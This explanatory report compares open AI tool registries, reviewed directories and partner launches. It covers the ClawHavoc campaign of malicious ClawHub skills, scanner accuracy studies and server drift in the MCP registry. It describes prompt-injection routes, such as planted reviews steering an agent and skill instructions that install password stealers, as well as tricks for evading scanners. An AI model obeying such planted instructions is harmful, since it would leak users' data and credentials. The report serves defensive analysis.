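PolicyLayer, which sells controls for AI agents, proposes the simplest rule, that no single session should have all three capabilities. A harness could enforce this when the user connects a tool, by refusing the messaging tool while the company files and the reviews are active. It could instead allow all three tools and, once the model has read both private files and outside content, block messages for the rest of the session or ask the user to approve each one. The second version permits more work, but the approval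 option relies on users to read what they approve.

Unlike filters, these rules don't depend on recognising an attack. Willison is suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks. An attacker whose first email fails can send more, and one of them may get past a filter, but none can use a route that the rules block. Filters are still worth having, and the best measured results for browser agents are much better than 95%.

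However, many useful tasks need all three capabilities. To arrange a dinner, an assistant may have to check a private calendar, read reviews and send a reservation. A strict rule would forbid this, so a harness might instead let the model send data only to the booking service the user chose, and only the date, the time and the number of people. A planted review might still lead the assistant to book the wrong restaurant, but the attacker could not easily use it to obtain the rest of the calendar. If the booking form also had a free-text field for notes, the harness would have to restrict that as well, because an attacker who owned the restaurant could read any private data the model put there.

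## Open registries that publish without prior review

A harness's rules matter most when nobody has checked the tools beforehand, as in an open registry. The registry's operator removes bad tools only after someone finds them, so users get new tools quickly but may also get malicious ones. Early in 2026, attackers put hundreds of malicious skills into ClawHub, the skill registry of the open-source agent OpenClaw. A less dramatic problem in the public registry of MCP servers is that many servers change their descriptions or move to other computers while keeping their names.

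### Publishing in the MCP registry

The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and is still in preview, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. To list its server there, the booking company would first upload the program to a public software store such as npm, then log in to the registry and submit a short file with the server's name, description, version number and location. Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart* explains that the registry keeps this file but not the program. A company that runs the server on its own computers gives a web address instead.

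The registry checks whether publishers are entitled to the names they use, but not what their programs do. A publisher who logs in through GitHub has to use a name that begins with their GitHub account name. According to Model Context Protocol, a company that uses its web domain in the name has to prove that it controls the domain. A stranger therefore shouldn't be able to publish under OpenTable's domain, but could still offer an unofficial table-booking server under their own name.

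This check had a gap in 2026. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes a flaw that affected container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. If the site storing the image returned a "too many requests" error, the registry accepted the submission without checking who owned the image.

The rules on content are loose. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the registry removes illegal material, malware, spam and servers that don't work. It keeps buggy servers and those with security vulnerabilities, so a program with a flaw like mcp-remote's could stay. Anyone can report a malicious server, and the maintainers can take it down, but the policy advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

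The maintainers chose this arrangement deliberately, because they expect stores such as npm to look for malware and other catalogues to pick the better servers from the open list. GitHub, for example, launched its own MCP registry as a curated directory of servers from partners and open-source developers. Socket, a software security company, quotes the maintainer Antanavicius as saying that source code scanning and measures against malicious tool descriptions would come only after the first version.

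### ClawHub at the start of 2026

OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, where it can open files and run commands. The programmer Peter Steinberger wrote the first version as a weekend project in November 2025. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in four days around the end of January, OpenClaw gained more than 60,000 GitHub stars, which work much like bookmarks.

Publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a GitHub account at least a week old and a folder containing an instruction file, SKILL.md. According to OpenClaw Lab, the age rule was meant to slow abuse without blocking honest contributors, but an attacker could wait a week or use an older account. Once a user installed the skill, OpenClaw could follow its instructions with access to that user's files and accounts.

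### The ClawHavoc campaign

At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) found that 341 (12%) were malicious and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent helped with the search, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding.

The 335 skills had ordinary names, such as "youtube-summarize-pro", and professional-looking documentation. The "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program to install first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't inspect. On a Mac, the user had to copy a command from a web page into the Terminal. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The skill's folder didn't have to contain malware, since the user downloaded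 it separately.

Of the malicious skills, 111 posed as cryptocurrency tools, whose users are likely to hold cryptocurrency that attackers could steal. Another 29 had names such as "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own software.

Some of the six skills outside the main campaign were harder to spot. Two tools for a betting market did search the market, but a line deep in their code also gave the attacker control of the computer. A weather tool sent an outside website OpenClaw's configuration file, which can contain keys to other services.

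A human reviewer would probably have stopped most of ClawHavoc, because the 335 skills used nearly identical instructions and summarising a video doesn't normally require an unknown program from a stranger's web page. The betting tools might well have passed review, because a reviewer who tried a search would have seen it work.

Later counts are hard to reconcile. On 16 February, Koi reported 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Their number had more than doubled in two weeks, but their share had fallen from 12% to about 8%. Li and colleagues attribute the count of 824 to another security company, Bitdefender, and put the eventual total at 1,184. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives the same total but dates it to 5 February, eleven days before Koi's lower figure.

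The two sources for the total also disagree about the largest publisher. Li and colleagues attribute 354 of the 1,184 skills (30%) to one publisher, while VPN Central attributes 677 (57%) to one account and says that only 12 accounts published them all. Different treatment of deleted skills or repeated versions could explain the gap, but neither source gives this explanation. By either count, one publisher uploaded hundreds of malicious skills, so a cap on uploads would have slowed the campaign even without anyone reviewing the skills.

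All these figures are counts of skills, so they don't show how many people were harmed. VPN Central mentions thousands of downloads, but many people who downloaded a skill may never have followed its installation instructions.

### What ClawHub added

On 2 or 3 February, Steinberger added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink. If more than three users reported a skill, ClawHub hid it automatically, and a moderator could then delete or restore it.

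ClawHub also began checking every new skill with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus scanners. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub computes a fingerprint of the skill's files and checks whether VirusTotal already has a record of it. If not, ClawHub uploads the files, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts and describes what they would do. ClawHub blocks skills that the scan rates as malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and approves harmless ones. It repeats the scan every day. OpenClaw admitted that this was "not a silver bullet", since a skill can give an agent harmful instructions in plain English without containing any known malware.

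ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, addresses this weakness by checking whether the access a skill requests fits its stated purpose. For example, a skill that publishes posts needs access to the user's account, but a calculator doesn't. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists the resulting labels, which include Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious. A separate risk level describes how much power the skill has, so a legitimate skill can still have a high risk level.

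ClawHub remains an open registry because developers can still publish without waiting for human review. In practice, it has moved closer to Claude's directory, where many connectors get only an automatic scan. Anthropic scans connectors before listing them, while ClawHub scans skills after publishing them. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* adds that publishers with severe findings may have their listings hidden or lose their accounts.

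### Malicious skills that got past the scans

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. Two claimed to help users of the trading site TradingView but reused the ClawHavoc trick almost unchanged, with a "prerequisite" that installed a password stealer on Macs. Until mid-May, one had a Pass from ClawHub's audit and the other had no verdict.

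The skill omnicogg contained a command that installed the malware Atomic Stealer, followed by 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files to save time. VirusTotal rated the skill clean, and ClawScan's audit was still in review in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had described the attack in March.

The two remaining skills made money without installing malware. One, money-radar, gave financial advice and always recommended products through links that could earn its publisher a commission. It fetched the list of products from the publisher's website before each answer, so the publisher could change the advice without changing the skill. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, and the operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any. A virus scanner would find little in either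 skill because the abuse is in the business arrangement.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that it would also use NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner. The earlier scans missed these five skills, but Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined, so the scans' failure rate can't be calculated from its findings. Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against such attacks, including Koi's products.

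### How much the scanners catch

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. The registry had grown from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days, too many for a few moderators to read. Three scanners each gave a clear verdict on 61,990 of the skills. Of these, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 446 by all three.

To find out which scanner was right, the researchers needed skills whose files they could match exactly to the scanned version. Only 276 qualified, and they sampled 180 of these. Two people with software security experience labelled each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements and flagged 69. The table gives the results, weighted to represent all 276.

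| Scanner | Share of the skills people flagged that it also flagged | Share of the other skills that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.72% |
| Fixed rules for code and text | 21.67% | 4.62% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% |

Even the skills that no scanner had flagged were often questionable. The human reviewers flagged an estimated 24% of them.

The reviewers flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved a person's attention, including concerns about privacy or money, so these figures aren't malware detection rates. VirusTotal did badly partly because it checks for something narrower. The 276 skills were also an unusual group, since their latest versions dated from March or earlier and they made up less than half a percent of the registry. The results are better evidence that a Pass can't replace human review than of any scanner's exact accuracy.

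*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, which began with ClawHub's audit reports on about 85,000 skills. SkillSpector reported at least one high-risk problem in 50.4% of them, but AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, did so in only 28.0%. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills, so many users will presumably learn to ignore its advice.

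Yang and colleagues then ran the scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The table shows results for the three scanners that ClawHub uses, some of them run with two different language models.

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| SkillSpector with Qwen3.6 | 31.3% | 7.0% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
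| AI-Infra-Guard with Qwen3.6 | 12.5% | 13.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |

Because most skills in a registry are harmless, a false alarm rate of 22% means blocking many harmless skills. If 1,000 of a registry's 100,000 skills were malicious, SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 would catch 942 of them but also block about 22,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to check about 24 blocked skills, on average, to find one that was malicious.

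Many false alarms came from normal behaviour. One scanner blocked a telephone-call skill because it sent its access key to the company that had issued it, as logging in requires. In 64% to 90% of misses by scanners that used a language model, the scanner had identified the malicious part but rated it too low or dismissed it. AI-Infra-Guard sometimes dismissed instructions to run an outside program because that program wasn't in the skill's folder, although ClawHavoc used exactly this kind of instruction.

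The verdicts were also unstable. Across three identical runs on one set of real skills, AI-Infra-Guard with Qwen3.6 changed its verdict on 64% of them. An attacker could exploit this by uploading the same skill several times.

Some of these faults look easy to fix. Yang and colleagues rewrote the instructions for skill-vetter, a free scanner that no registry in the study had adopted. In one test with GPT-5.4, the scanner's average number of false alarms fell from 66 to 9 out of 150 harmless skills, and it missed fewer malicious ones.

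The test was probably easier than screening a real registry in one respect, because Yang and colleagues left out skills whose intent was unclear. Other researchers had also invented 643 of the 886 malicious skills. ClawHub may use different models or settings from those tested, so its error rates could be higher or lower.

### Silent drift in the MCP registry

Scanning a tool once is of limited use if the tool later changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Publishers can't edit the record of an existing version, but they can add a new version with different content. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had silent drift, which Kraishan defines as a change in meaning or destination while the identifiers stay the same. 370 of the 8,900 (4.2%) had moved to a different host, so an application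 that connected to the same name would now be sending data to another computer.

Most of these changes are surely harmless. The most common was a new description, which 36.4% of the servers had, and a company may move its server because it has found a cheaper hosting provider. But neither the registry's records nor the user's application can show whether the company moved the server or an attacker took it over. Among servers that changed what they advertised, at least half made their first change on the day they appeared.

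The figures leave out changes to a server's tools, which may be the most important changes, because the registry doesn't record which tools a server offers. If the booking company changed its tool to request passport numbers, Kraishan's method would not detect it.

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for known weaknesses and found at least one serious problem in 11.1% of them. A hand check of 414 results showed many false alarms, and correcting for these lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. Most of the serious problems were servers that anyone could connect to without a login. Servers with silent drift had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding, perhaps because hasty developers are more likely to cause both. GitHub stars had almost no relation to the number of findings, so popularity is a poor safety check.

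The search found no tool description with openly malicious instructions, like those behind the "Fact of the Day" attack. This doesn't show that the MCP registry is safer than ClawHub. Kraishan's patterns would miss disguised instructions, and the search left out ordinary documentation files, which in ClawHavoc's skills contained the instructions for users to download malware. A third of the registry's servers had no code available to search, and only one person did the manual check.

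### What openness offers

Prior review has drawbacks too, including delay. Some developers have waited weeks or months for approval from Anthropic or OpenAI. In an open registry, they could have published at once and corrected a mistake the next day.

An open registry can also publish tools that few people want. If a volunteer writes a tool for one town's bus timetable, no AI company is likely to choose it for a launch, and a reviewer with a long queue has little reason to review it quickly. There seems to be demand for obscure tools. Xiong and Zhang found that the less popular half of ClawHub's skills accounted for 19% of its 62 million downloads, although downloads don't prove use.

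Outsiders can inspect much of what an open registry lists. About 79% of the servers in the MCP registry link to a GitHub repository, and Koi examined every skill on ClawHub without needing permission. Researchers can read the programs behind ChatGPT's plugins or Claude's hosted connectors only if the owners publish them. However, public code protects users only if somebody reads it, and 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment. Registries can also become less open. During Xiong and Zhang's study, ClawHub's public archive of skill files became inaccessible and its pages stopped showing the text of comments.

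An open registry lets a small competitor of OpenTable publish a tool without waiting for an invitation from OpenAI. Under its policy, the MCP registry won't remove a server for doing the same thing as another. This answers part of the objection to partner launches, though a listing doesn't guarantee that any assistant will recommend the tool.

### Protection without a gatekeeper

Supporters of open registries can point to several defences that don't depend on prior review, such as running the tool in a sandbox, which limits the damage even if nobody has recognised the tool as malicious. Docker (2025), which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, offers MCP servers packaged this way. But a container around a skill would not have protected a ClawHavoc victim who pasted the command into the Terminal, because the command would have run outside the container.

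Users can also pin a tool so that their application keeps running the exact version they approved. Docker ties each server it builds to one recorded state of the source code. Pinning stops programs on the user's computer from changing unnoticed, but it also delays security fixes. It offers less protection when someone else runs the server, because they can change the program without changing the server's address. Kraishan recommends that applications at least remember a server's host and warn the user if the host changes.

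A digital signature or a verified name shows who published a tool, which can stop a stranger from issuing a fake update in OpenTable's name. But it doesn't show whether the publisher is honest, and an attacker can verify their own account.

Companies can go further and limit their staff to tools on an approved list. *Model Context Protocol Registry* gives the example of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that an organisation can restrict to the servers in a registry it has chosen. A company's staff know which data needs protection, so they may judge a tool better than an outside reviewer could, but a family or a two-person shop has nobody to vet tools.

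None of these measures removes instructions planted in a legitimate tool's results, but prior review doesn't either. The measures mostly help against malicious tools and tools whose behavior changes without notice. They also leave more decisions to users, many of whom will install a tool without changing any settings.

### Open registries, directories and partner launches compared

| | Open registry | Reviewed directory | Partner launch |
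|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Available when the developer publishes it | Days to months in reported cases, faster with automated checks | Partners are ready on the first day, and others wait (over ten weeks for ChatGPT apps) |
| Coverage | 21,643 MCP servers and 65,175 ClawHub skills in mid-2026 | More than 300 outside connectors for Claude | Seven companies for the first ChatGPT apps |
| Faults it is suited to catching | Known malware and whatever users report, usually after publication | Obvious malice, broken tools and false labels, plus some later changes if the developer rescans | Careless mistakes in joint testing, with malicious tools unlikely from the start |
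| Faults it tends to miss | New or disguised attacks, silent drift, hostile content, harmful combinations | Changes to the program behind a tool, hostile content, harmful combinations | Hostile content, theft of the partner's keys, combinations with tools added later |
| Who bears the cost of failure | Mostly the user, since the publisher may be untraceable | The user first, though the toolmaker can lose its listing | The user first, but partner and developer both risk their reputations |

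The last row reflects what each operator promises. The MCP registry's operators tell users to expect little protection. Anthropic says its directory terms require toolmakers to maintain security standards and investigate reported vulnerabilities. The terms don't oblige Anthropic to list or keep any tool. A partner is easier to hold to account, which helps users seeking compensation but doesn't undo a leak of their emails.

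Comparing these approaches by setting Koi's 12% beside a figure from a reviewed directory would be misleading, because the studies measured different things. Koi looked for malware, Xiong and Zhang's reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, and Kraishan searched code for patterns. Neither Kraishan nor Xiong and Zhang applied the same test to a reviewed directory, and Yang and colleagues tested scanners rather than catalogues. Kraishan also cites a study by Li and Gao that found 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 entries in six registries, but gives only the total for all six, so the figure doesn't show whether reviewed catalogues did better.

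Raw rates can't show how much review helps unless researchers run the same test on both kinds of catalogue. Even then, a lower rate in a reviewed directory could mean that reviewers rejected the bad tools or that careless developers never applied. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating Cheng and colleagues' experiment with the same test tools in both kinds of catalogue and checking how many of the tools users could still install a month later.
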